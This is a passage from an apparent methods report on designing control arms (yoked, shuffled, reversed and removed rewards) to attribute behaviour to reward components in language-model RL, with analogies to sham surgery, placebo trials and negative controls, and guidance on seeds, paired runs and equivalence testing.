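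The contingent copies started the new task 2.92 points ahead. Schulz subtracted this lead from their gain, but a higher starting probability can also make learning faster. In the first experiment, he examined this possibility by building a simplified model of each copy from its weights. The model combined the copy's starting answers with the way a training step would change them. The forecast advantages for the four targets ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the actual advantages from 3.27 to 5.39. When he gave both twins the same response to training but left their starting answers unchanged, the forecast advantage nearly disappeared. He reported no such analysis for the second experiment.

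Schulz also leaves open whether the rewards had to depend on the answers. The contingent copies' updates consistently favored BA, while the other copies' updates largely canceled out. Any training that pushes consistently in one direction might have the same effect, as the success of the imitating copies suggests.

### Passive agents

Fixing the behavior can itself impair learning. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based an experiment on a 1963 study of two kittens, one of which moved around while the other was carried along and saw the same things. Only the kitten that moved around developed normal vision. The 2021 experiment paired two agents that learned to play Atari games. Only the active agent played, but both trained on its experience in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn, even though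 the same data had been enough for the active agent.

In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a partly trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the games the original continued to play. Although the copy started with the same weights, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Their main explanation is that a passive agent can overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in its data, and it cannot correct the estimate by trying the action.

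These agents estimated the value of each action, which GRPO doesn't do, so the same failure may not occur in language models. But the result shows that learning from an agent's own actions can differ greatly from learning from another agent's. In Schulz's second experiment, neither copy chose its answers, so the comparison between them is fair. The effect might still be larger or smaller in ordinary training, where models write their own answers.

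### How far the evidence goes

Schulz's models were small, and he trained only 37.7 million parameters in the last four of 28 layers. In the first stage, the models' answers were two letters long, and they could already give the rewarded answer before training. The 16 pairs in the second experiment agreed, which shows that the result didn't depend on a particular schedule of rewards. But all the pairs came from the same starting model, so the result may not hold for others. Schulz suggests testing the idea in real training by assigning rewards at random for a growing share of prompts. If he is right, models should learn later tasks more slowly as that share grows.

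Yoking also has a limitation that bigger models won't remove. When researchers reward pigeons for varying their behavior, they often compare them with yoked partners that can earn the same rewards by repeating themselves. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* argues that this comparison leaves out an important cause, because animals also vary their behavior when a familiar response stops working, and no response consistently stops working for the yoked partner. A language model may likewise try new methods because its old ones keep failing. If its answers become more varied than a yoked model's, the cause could be the reward for successful new methods or the failure of the old ones.

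### Adding a yoked arm to a training run

For a run that uses GRPO, the procedure could be as follows.

1. **Record the original run.** Save the starting weights and the order of the prompts. For every update, log each answer's total reward, its prompt and its position in the group.

2. **Start the yoked run from the same weights, but with a different seed for sampling answers.** If training is exactly reproducible, a yoked run with the same seed will write the same first answers, get the same rewards and make the same update. This will continue until the end, and the "yoked" run will be a perfect copy of the original.

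3. **Replay the rewards in place.** The first answer to each prompt gets the reward that the first answer earned in the original run, and so on through the group. The KL penalty should work as usual. Replaying only one reward component is possible, but the model will still learn from the others, as Schulz's yoked copies learned from the cost.

4. **Give each yoked run a single partner.** Averaging the rewards of several runs would turn ones and zeros into fractions. Groups whose rewards would all have been equal would then often contain small differences, which GRPO would enlarge when it divided by the standard deviation.

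5. **Check that the link is gone, prompt by prompt.** Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. If the yoked model is as accurate as its partner, its correct answers will earn a reward 82% of the time and its wrong ones 18% of the time, simply because easy prompts have more of both correct answers and rewards. Over the whole dataset, *J* will be 0.64, even though it is zero for each prompt. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so this does no harm. With an algorithm that uses the same baseline for all prompts, the yoked run would reinforce whatever the model tends to do on easy problems.

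6. **Compare the size of the updates.** Equal rewards don't guarantee equal updates. For example, if the yoked model's answers become longer, the same advantages will apply to more tokens.

7. **Add two runs with fixed answers if the behavior could be a side effect of practice.** Researchers can sample a set of answers from the starting model before training. One run trains on these answers with their real rewards, and the other trains on the same answers in the same order, with the rewards shuffled within each group. A difference between these runs can't come from practicing different answers. If they don't differ but the original and yoked runs do, practice is a likely explanation, though the reward may also work only when the model learns from its own answers.

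## Sham and reversed treatments in medicine and psychology

Doctors have long had to separate the effects of a treatment from the effects of the circumstances in which it is given. Around 1800, healers treated arthritis by drawing metal rods called "tractors" over the skin. *The use of placebos in controlled trials of surgical interventions* (Wartolowska, Beard and Carr, 2017) describes how Haygarth tried wooden rods instead. These kept the ritual and the patients' hopes but removed the metal, which was supposed to provide the benefit. Comparisons like this helped to show that patients' expectations can make an ineffective treatment look effective.

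A *placebo*, or a *sham* if it imitates a procedure, holds constant the procedure, the attention and the patient's expectations, and removes the supposed active ingredient. Most of these have a counterpart in a training run:

| Medical trial | Training run |
|---|---|
| The procedure, such as an incision or a daily pill | The prompts, the number of updates and the size of the advantages |
| Attention from doctors | The effort researchers spend on tuning each arm |
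| The patients' expectations | Usually nothing, unless the prompt describes the reward |
| The assessors' expectations | The expectations of graders who know which arm an answer came from |
| The natural course of the illness | Changes that the other reward components produce anyway |
| The supposed active ingredient | The link between the suspected component and the model's behavior |

The random-reward arm comes closest to a placebo because it keeps the training updates but breaks the link between behavior and reward. Differences in tuning effort between the arms are easy to overlook. If a team spends weeks finding good settings for the original reward and then runs the random arm once with the same settings, the original arm may do better partly because the settings suit it.

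Patients in a placebo group can improve for reasons other than the placebo. In 1955, the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher reported that placebos had satisfactorily relieved 35% of 1,082 patients in 15 trials. *The powerful placebo effect* (1997) describes a reanalysis that found no evidence of a placebo effect in any of those trials, because other factors, such as spontaneous improvement, could explain the results. *Interaction between drug and placebo effects* also mentions regression to the mean. People tend to join a trial when their symptoms are unusually bad, so many would feel better a month later without any treatment. Similarly, if researchers select problems that a model failed on one attempt, it will solve some of them on the next attempt even without training.

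### Sham surgery for angina

In the 1950s, surgeons treated angina, chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart, by tying off the internal mammary arteries in the chest wall. They hoped this would send more blood to the heart, and many patients felt much better afterwards.

Cobb and his colleagues doubted that the operation worked and tested it on 17 patients in 1959. Eight had the operation, and nine had only a local anesthetic and a skin incision. According to *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016), five patients in each group reported significant improvement, and only two patients, both from the sham group, did better on the exercise tests. *Strengthening the ethical assessment of placebo-controlled surgical trials* describes one sham patient whose exercise tolerance rose from 4 to 10 minutes. If he had received the real operation in a study without a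 control group, his improvement would have been credited to the surgery.

Dimond, Kittle and Crockett published a second trial in 1960, *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*. Ten of the 13 patients who had the real operation showed lasting improvement, and so did all five who had the sham. One sham patient said he had felt the difference the moment the surgeon tied off his arteries, although they had not been tied. Exercise still produced abnormal heart tracings in 13 of the 15 patients who felt better.

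The two trials showed that patients' reports could not justify the operation, but they were too small to show that it had no effect. Cobb's improvement rates of 63% and 56% are consistent with anything from a benefit of about 54 percentage points to a harm of about 40.

Bigler, Kieninger-Gräfitsch and colleagues (2024) revived the idea in *Clinical Efficacy of Permanent Internal Mammary Artery Occlusion in Chronic Coronary Syndrome*. They blocked one of the arteries with a small plug in 50 patients and gave 51 others a sham procedure. Average exercise time rose by 23 seconds with the plug and 4 seconds with the sham, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44). The trial also stopped well short of its planned 246 patients. But when the researchers briefly blocked a coronary artery with a balloon, 20 of 48 patients with the plug no longer had angina, compared with 9 of 47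 without it.

An index of blood flow through alternative routes also improved with the plug, from 0.120 to 0.142, and worsened with the sham, from 0.168 to 0.126. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups started at different levels and ended close together. Regression to the mean could explain part of these changes.

### Sham surgery on the knee

A larger trial tested arthroscopic surgery, in which surgeons work inside a joint through small incisions. In uncontrolled studies, about half of the patients with osteoarthritis of the knee had reported less pain afterwards. *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2002) randomly assigned 180 patients to have the joint rinsed, to have it rinsed and the damaged tissue trimmed, or to have a sham operation.

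In the sham procedure, the surgeon made three one-centimeter incisions, asked for the instruments, moved the knee and splashed salt water to imitate the sound of rinsing, but put nothing into the joint. The patient stayed in the operating room for the usual time and spent the night in the hospital, where the nurses did not know which procedure the surgeon had performed.

After two years, average pain on a scale from 0 to 100 was 51.6 in the sham group, 53.7 after rinsing and 51.4 after rinsing and trimming. Moseley and colleagues considered 13.5 points the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The 0.2-point advantage of rinsing and trimming over the sham was uncertain by about 9 points in either direction, so the trial, unlike Cobb's, could rule out a worthwhile average benefit.

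As a manipulation check, Moseley and colleagues also asked patients which procedure they thought they had received. Two weeks after surgery, 13.8% of the sham group and 13.2% of the other patients guessed that they had received the sham. The groups therefore had similar beliefs, even though the sham patients were given a sedative and an opioid instead of general anesthesia.

A sham treatment tests the effect of whatever it leaves out. *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy for a Degenerative Meniscus Tear Is Not Cost Effective* describes a Finnish trial in which surgeons looked inside the knee joint in both groups but trimmed the torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee, in only one. This design tests the trimming alone, whereas Moseley's sham left out everything that surgeons do inside the joint. Randomizing one reward component is like the Finnish sham, and yoking the total reward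 is like Moseley's.

The Finnish team published its ten-year results in April 2026. According to *Genou : cette opération très courante remise en question* (Coucke-Haddad, 2026), the surgery had no long-term benefit and may have doubled the risk of severe osteoarthritis. A sham comparison can therefore show that the supposed active ingredient does harm, just as the removed arm in the Connect Four experiment suggested that the move scores were hurting the players.

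In *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery*, Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2016) reviewed ten such trials and found that eight had failed to show that the real operation was better. Researchers are more likely to run a sham trial when they already doubt an operation, as Cobb did, and they don't need one for treatments that clearly work, such as setting a broken leg, so the result doesn't mean that 80% of all operations are useless.

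### Neurofeedback with another child's brain waves

In neurofeedback, sensors on the scalp record a person's brain waves, and a computer rewards the person for producing a chosen pattern. Neurofeedback is one of the closest medical parallels to reinforcement learning because the treatment itself is a reward. One version for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) rewards children for lowering the ratio of slow theta waves to faster beta waves.

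*Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2020) tested this version on 144 children aged 7 to 10. The control children had the same number of sessions, with the same length and appearance, but their rewards depended on a recording of another child's brain waves (Neurofeedback Collaborative Group, 2023, *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, a follow-up of the same trial), which in effect made them a yoked arm.

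By the end of treatment, parents' and teachers' ratings of the children's inattention had improved by 1.5 standard deviations in both groups, a very large change. The groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations (*p* = 0.965). Clinicians judged that 61% of the treated children and 54% of the controls had responded, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the sham group, researchers would have credited the whole improvement to the brain-wave training.

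One result favored the real treatment. At 13 months, the treated children needed significantly less medication than the controls (*p* = 0.012). But this was not the trial's main outcome, and comparing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. At 25 months, 38.6% of the treated children and 57.1% of the controls needed medication (*p* = 0.059).

The trial can't show why both groups improved. The children had practiced sitting still and concentrating for many sessions, they were getting older, and their parents expected progress. An untreated group would have helped separate the effect of the sessions from that of time. The sham may also have kept some useful feedback. To make it convincing, the researchers added the disturbances from each control child's own movements and blinks to the recording. If moving affected the rewards, these children could still have learned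 to keep still, much as Schulz's yoked copies could still learn to avoid the penalty.

### Rewarding the opposite response

Brain-wave training is also easy to reverse. In 1976, Lubar and Shouse described a hyperactive child whom they had rewarded for producing waves of 12 to 14 cycles per second without slower waves of 4 to 7 cycles. The child became calmer, then restless again when they rewarded the slow waves instead. This reversal is better evidence than improvement alone that the direction of the reward affected the child's behavior, because a child who was simply growing up would not have become restless again when the reward changed. But the study described only one child, and the people running the training knew which waves were being rewarded in each phase.

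The most famous experiment of this kind seemed much stronger. In 1967, Miller and DiCara set out to show that rats could learn to control their heart rate. A rat can raise its heart rate by struggling, so they paralyzed the animals with curare and kept them alive on a respirator. They rewarded some rats for a faster heartbeat and others for a slower one by electrically stimulating a reward area of the brain. Heart rate changed by about 20% on average in the rewarded direction.

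In the terms of this report, the directional effect was about 20% and the non-directional effect was close to zero. Stress, the drug or the stimulation itself might have changed the rats' heart rates, but should have affected both groups equally. A related experiment rewarded some rats for changes in heart rate and others for contracting or relaxing the intestine. Neither group showed corresponding changes in the response that was not rewarded, so general arousal could not easily explain the results either.

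But the effect did not hold up. Other researchers had mixed results. In a 1974 set of three punishment experiments, heart rate changed in both directions as intended in two but not in the third. Miller spent years trying to reproduce the original findings, but in 1986 he and Dworkin reported that they had failed, even with better control of the paralyzed animals' condition.

Nobody has established what went wrong. A reversed arm protects against causes that affect both arms alike, but not against an error that changes direction along with the reward. For example, a rat's heart rate can depend strongly on the method of paralysis and the respirator's settings, so an experimenter who knew which rats' heart rates were supposed to rise could have unintentionally adjusted the respirator differently for the two groups. Dropping animals that "failed to learn" from both groups would also make random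 changes look like learning in both directions.

The same could happen with language models. Suppose researchers assume a run is broken and restart it whenever answers get longer under the original reward or shorter under the reversed one. The remaining runs will show a directional effect even if the reward has none. The best protection is to decide before training when to restart a run and which checkpoint to evaluate, and to have another team repeat the experiment with its own code.

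### Crossing what people receive with what they are told

In an ordinary placebo trial, researchers estimate a drug's effect by subtracting the placebo group's improvement from the drug group's. This assumes that the effects of the drug and of expecting it add together. The *balanced placebo design* tests that assumption by varying the drug and the expectation separately. Half the participants are told they are getting the drug and half that they are getting a placebo, but only some in each half get what they were told they would. According to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, researchers have mostly used the design to study alcohol and caffeine.

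Suppose average pain falls by these amounts on a scale of 100:

| | Receives the drug | Receives a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Hears "drug" | 50 | 30 |
| Hears "placebo" | 40 | 10 |

Among people who expect a placebo, the drug reduces pain by 30 points more than the placebo does. Among people who receive a placebo, expecting the drug adds 20 points. If these effects were additive, people who both expect and receive the drug would have a reduction of 60 points, which is 50 more than the 10 in the bottom right cell. Their actual reduction is 50 points. If the patients in an ordinary trial respond like those in the top row, the measured drug effect will be only 20 points.

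*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* used the design to test lidocaine, a local anesthetic, on people who had received a painful injection. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The experimenters had made the placebo effect strong, for example by mixing the painkiller in full view, so the difference may be smaller in other trials.

The main ethical objection is that the design deceives participants in two of its four groups, as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out. The deception can also fail, because someone who is told they received a placebo and then feels drunk will stop believing it. Their group will then no longer measure the drug's effect without the expectation. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* proposes an alternative in which everyone expects to receive the drug on one occasion and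 the placebo on the other, in an unknown order. Some participants actually receive the drug twice, and others the placebo twice. This makes the instructions more believable, but it still deceives two of the four groups.

The same layout can separate a reward from anything that might change its effect. For OpenAI's goblins, four arms, with and without the Nerdy reward and the playful prompt, would show how much each contributed and whether the reward had a larger effect when the prompt was present. (Telling a model one thing about its reward and giving it another is a different experiment, closer to the original design.)

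### Effects that should be absent

Epidemiologists often can't assign treatments, so they look for other ways to detect a misleading comparison. People who choose to get vaccinated, for example, may be healthier or more careful than those who don't. In 2010, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen proposed that researchers repeat the analysis with a *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment can't affect or an exposure that can't affect the outcome. If an association appears anyway, something other than the treatment must be producing it.

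*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a comparison of COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. Researchers believe the vaccines can't affect infections in the first ten days, so a difference between the groups in that period would reveal a bias.

Political scientists and economists call similar checks *placebo tests*, although nobody receives a placebo. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* cites a definition of them as checks for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold. For example, if a new law seems to have reduced unemployment, researchers might repeat the analysis as though the law had taken effect a year earlier. An equally large "effect" on that date would suggest that unemployment was already falling for other reasons.

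These checks detect only the biases they share with the real comparison. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a 2026 guide, therefore advises researchers to list the likely sources of bias first and then look for a control that the same sources would affect. The ten-day check could detect a difference in how careful people were around the time of vaccination, but it would miss a difference in how often they got tested three months later.

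Some negative controls have little in common with the comparison they are meant to check. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* compared 605,453 people who received a flu vaccine on odd-numbered days with 571,291 who received one on even-numbered days. This comparison can expose a serious mistake in the analysis, but it can't show whether healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, because health doesn't affect whether someone is vaccinated on an odd or even day. The study also used outcomes such as ingrown toenails and hearing-aid fittings, which are better at detecting differences in how often people see a doctor.

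Even a suitable negative control can mislead. *Negative controls* explains that two biases may cancel out in the control but not in the real comparison, and that measurement errors may create an association in the control without affecting the main result.

A negative control can be useful when retraining a model is too expensive. In the goblin case, one could count other playful words that the Nerdy reward did not favor. If those words had become more common at the same rate as "goblin", the playful prompt or the new training data would be a more likely cause than the reward. In an experiment with several arms, the simplest placebo test is to compare the arms before the first update. They should perform equally well, and a difference would suggest that they started from different weights or that the researchers evaluated them differently. The test can't detect an error that begins with training,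 such as a higher learning rate in one arm.

### Why a reversed reward is not a placebo

A reversed reward is an active treatment, so its counterpart in a trial of a stimulant would be a sedative, not a sugar pill. If students score 70 on a concentration test with the stimulant and 30 with the sedative, the sedative may account for the whole gap, much as the reversed move scores did in Connect Four.

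The sedative might also lower scores for a reason unrelated to concentration, such as students falling asleep and leaving questions blank. A reversed reward can have similar side effects. For example, if any wrong answer earns the reward, the model may learn to write nonsense.

Doctors can give the same patient a drug and a placebo in turn because most drugs wear off, but the effects of training stay in a model's weights. Reversing the reward halfway through a run, as Lubar and Shouse did with the child, therefore tests whether the new reward can undo the existing behavior. A model that keeps the behavior after the reversal may still have learned it from the original reward.

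A random reward resembles a sham operation, which involves a real wound, more than a sugar pill, which leaves the body more or less unchanged. If the wound did as much damage as Wang's noise reward, a useless operation could look beneficial by comparison. Adding a group that has no surgery can't fully solve this problem, because those patients know they had no operation, and this may affect how they feel. An untrained model has no such expectations, so comparing the random arm with it avoids the problem.

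## Analyzing the runs and reading unclear results

An experiment might train three models in each arm and score a thousand answers from each model. The sample size is then three per arm, not 3,000, because only separate training runs count as replicates.

In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) calls the mistake of counting every answer as a separate experimental unit *pseudoreplication*. A researcher who records a million packets in one run of a network simulator has observed one experimental unit a million times. The remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as the share of its answers that contain a caveat, and to calculate every statistic from those numbers.

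In one of Luan and colleagues' Connect Four comparisons, the *p*-value depended on whether games or training seeds were counted. Qwen players trained with or without extra move scores played 180 games per arm. In ten matched games, only the player trained without the scores won, and the reverse never happened. Counting games gives *p* = 0.002. But all ten games came from one training seed and repeated the same sequence of moves. Counting seeds gives one difference and two ties, so *p* = 1. Seven more seeds produced two differences in each direction and three ties.

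Answers to the same prompt also resemble one another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of noise. If an arm has *n* runs, the variance of its average is

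$$\frac{\sigma^2 + v}{n}$$

where σ² is the variance between runs with different seeds and *v* is the variance from testing each run on a limited number of items. Suppose the seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points and 30% of answers contain a caveat. With one run and 1,000 answers, the standard error is 3.3 points. Scoring 10,000 answers lowers it only to 3.0, while training four runs and scoring 1,000 answers from each lowers it to 1.7.

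Small tests still need repeating. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations of the same model. One of their benchmarks has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations. The extra evaluations take little compute compared with training, but they reduce only *v*.

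### How many runs are enough

Reinforcement learning studies have long used too few runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs per task were usual and that most papers compared averages or medians without stating their uncertainty. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs. For one pair of algorithms, the published ranking was probably backward. Even 50 runs left substantial uncertainty in the median score, so they urged researchers to report intervals instead of single numbers.

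Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives a formula for the number of runs per arm:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Δ is the true difference between the arms, and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Verma's runs σ was about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference 99.

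Other projects report much less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write programs, found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found 0.8 to 1.0 points among three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four runs per arm would be roughly enough to detect a 2-point difference.

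But three runs are too few to estimate σ well. If the results are normally distributed, an estimate of 1 point from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 points. Knopov and Shvai suggest planning with an upper confidence limit for σ from the pilot runs, because using the estimate itself often makes the experiment too small.

The variation between seeds also depends on what is measured. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing only the seed across three runs moved scores more than any change of data or recipe had. All three runs still reasoned entirely in Greek, in traces of 132 to 152 words. Enough seeds for a claim about language or length may therefore be far too few for a claim about accuracy.

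A standard deviation can also hide the most important runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and those runs fell more than one standard deviation from the mean. An experiment with three runs would miss such failures about a third of the time. With so few runs, a graph should show every run.

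### Pairing runs by seed and starting weights

Researchers can get more out of the same number of runs by pairing them. Each pair has one run from each arm, with the same starting weights, the same order of prompts and the same seed. The analysis then uses the difference within each pair. If both arms have a standard deviation of σ and their results have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the variance of the average difference is

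$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With eight pairs of runs and a standard deviation of 5 points in each condition, the standard error of the mean difference is 2.5 points if the paired runs are uncorrelated and 1.25 points if their correlation is 0.75. Achieving the same reduction without pairing would take four times as many runs.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) tested this by training a government policy in a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. In one version, basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero. Sharma also points out that pairing doesn't help if ρ is zero and makes the estimate less precise if ρ is negative.

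Sharing a seed may help less with language models. After the first updates, the models in a pair write different answers, and the same random numbers then select different words. Even rerunning the same model with the same seed doesn't always give the same result. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), paired reruns of an agent differed by as much as 47% in total reward. Sharing the starting weights is more dependable. If one starting checkpoint adds caveats to 50% of its answers and another to 30%, that difference cancels within each pair because both runs start from the same checkpoint.

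Krishnamachari warns against letting both runs in a pair share a single stream of random numbers. Shuffling a bonus uses extra draws, which could change the order of the prompts in the random arm, so the shuffling needs its own random number generator.

Paired runs also allow an *exact sign-flip test*. If the two reward rules had the same effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With *n* pairs there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs, and the *p*-value is the share of patterns whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Only two patterns, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as a result in which every pair agrees. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2/2ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ:

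| Pairs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest *p* | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.0078 | 0.00003 |

Five pairs can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. Schulz's experiments with 8 and 16 pairs produced the smallest possible p-values because every pair differed in the same direction. Tied pairs don't count, so eight pairs with two ties can't produce a smaller p-value than six pairs without ties.

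With three pairs, researchers often use a paired *t*-test instead. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on three seeds, with *p* = 0.012 and a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65. A sign-flip test of the same numbers gives *p* = 0.25. The *t*-test has more power because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, but three values are too few to check this.

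A *p*-value of 0.25 doesn't make a large, consistent effect doubtful. In the reversed-score experiment with Connect Four, the 44-point gap between the original and reversed arms also came from only three seeds. A *t*-interval for that gap runs from 33 to 54 points and is more informative than either *p*-value.

### Claims of no effect

If two arms don't differ significantly, the reward may have made no difference, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. A claim of no effect needs an *equivalence test*. Researchers decide before training how small a difference would be unimportant, for example 3 points either way. They can claim equivalence if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. (The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

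Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 on a measure of how well a model detects unfamiliar images, which was within the 0.01 margin, but the test could not establish equivalence (*p* = 0.33). With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method.

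Another good practice is to report the largest effect the data still allow. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) does this for a constraint that brought no gain. Its intervals ruled out improvements in the loss above 0.0049 in one comparison and above 0.0003 in another. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes that its main intervals leave out variation between runs. Taking two control seeds into account, it estimates that it could detect differences of about 0.03 and bases no claim on smaller ones.

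Even a precisely measured zero effect may hold only for the amount of training in the experiment. Luan and colleagues ran an earlier, much shorter version of their reversed-score experiment, with five seeds and 20 training games per run. The players won 37.3% of games with the original move scores and 38.7% with the reversed ones. After 20,000 training games, reversing the scores badly hurt play. A reward component can also be too weak to matter. *What Outcome RL Buys* describes a reward for reaching milestones that was zero 96.7% of the time and never changed the sign of an advantage, so an arm that reversed it would have been almost the same as the original.

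### Choosing the measure, the endpoint and the runs in advance

Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a team may look at several behaviors at several points in training. Some comparisons will probably look impressive by chance. Krishnamachari advises researchers to name one main measure and one main comparison before the first run, and to correct the other comparisons for the number of tests.

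The team should also use the same fixed number of updates for every arm, rather than stopping each run when its reward levels off. The arms have different rewards by design, so they may level off at different times. The model can also keep changing while its reward stays flat. Verma describes a search agent whose reward held steady at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Picking the best checkpoint afterwards exaggerates the result. One of Verma's checkpoints answered 66.7% of trivia questions correctly in a test of about 36 questions, but only 55.6% in a test of 500. Picking the best seed has the same effect. If results are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a team that compares the best of five original runs with a single reversed run should expect a gap of 5.8 points even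 if the reward has no effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that two algorithms' apparent advantage over an older one came mostly from reporting maximum scores.

*MLToolBench* (2026) avoided both problems by reporting the final checkpoint of every seed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) went further by writing down a rule for generating all 30 seeds before any run started. Besides setting the rule for failed runs in advance, teams should follow Krishnamachari's advice to report how many runs they dropped. If runs crash more often in one arm than another, that difference is also a finding.

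### An invented study of a brevity bonus

The following study is invented. A company rewards its model for correct answers and adds a bonus for short ones. After training, the model gives fewer caveats, such as a warning that a medicine is unsafe during pregnancy, and people blame the bonus. The company trains six models in each of four arms and measures how often their answers contain a needed caveat:

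| Condition | Answers with a caveat |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40% |
| Bonus removed | 31% |
| Bonus shuffled among answers to the same prompt | 32% |
| Original bonus | 22% |
| Reversed bonus (rewards long answers) | 45% |

With the original reward, the rate fell 18 points, from 40% to 22%. Without the bonus it still fell 9 points, to 31%, so half of the drop would have happened anyway. That half must come from either the correctness reward or training in general, and a yoked arm could help tell which. Shuffling the bonus had almost the same effect as removing it, so the other half didn't come from adding variation to the reward.

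The directional and non-directional effects, as defined earlier, are

$$D = \frac{22 - 45}{2} = -11.5, \qquad N = \frac{22 + 45}{2} - 31 = +2.5$$

The 9 points lost without the bonus and the other two terms add up to the full change: −9 + 2.5 − 11.5 = −18. The negative *D* means rewarding brevity reduces caveats and rewarding length increases them.

*N* is less certain than *D* because it also includes the error of the removed arm. If each arm has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and the runs are unpaired, the 95% interval is −13.3 to −9.7 for *D* and −0.7 to 5.7 for *N*. The company can be confident that the direction of the bonus matters, but *N* could be zero. Based on the removed arm, dropping the bonus should restore about 9 points, not 18.

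Now suppose that everything stays the same except that the reversed arm ends at 23% instead of 45%. Then

$$D = \frac{22 - 23}{2} = -0.5, \qquad N = \frac{22 + 23}{2} - 31 = -8.5$$

The original arm's caveat rate is still 9 points lower than the removed arm's, so the bonus still does harm and dropping it should help. But the results no longer support the explanation that the model leaves out caveats because it is rewarded for brevity, since rewarding long answers does the same damage. The 90% interval for *D* is −2.0 to 1.0, so if the company had chosen a margin of 3 points in advance, it could claim that the bonus's direction makes no important difference. The shuffled arm is still at 32%, so a bonus unrelated to length doesn't do this damage.

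Any incentive about length might distract the model from the content of its answers. Or the two arms might lose their caveats for different reasons. The original model might cut them to save words, while the reversed model might pad its answers with repetition and hit the length limit before reaching them. Both would produce the same *N*. The company should first check that answers did get longer in the reversed arm, and then read a sample from each arm.

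### Results that mislead

A reversed reward can destroy an ability that the behavior depends on. Suppose Luan and colleagues had asked whether their move scores teach players to create two threats at once. The players with reversed scores would presumably have done this very rarely, but they may also have played too badly to do it on purpose. The original scores would then seem to encourage double threats more specifically than they did. The sign of this problem is that skills the reward didn't target collapse at the same time. Comparing the arms at an earlier checkpoint, before those skills decline, can help if the team decided in advance how to choose the checkpoint. Counting the behavior only in answers that still make sense is riskier, because the few such answers from a damaged model may be unusual in other ways.

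As the goblin example showed, a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change in one direction. This is a likely problem when the untrained model or the removed arm is already near a limit and one of the two opposite arms barely moves. The team can choose prompts with a starting rate closer to the middle, or use a finer measure, such as the probability the model gives to the word "goblin" instead of whether the word appears.

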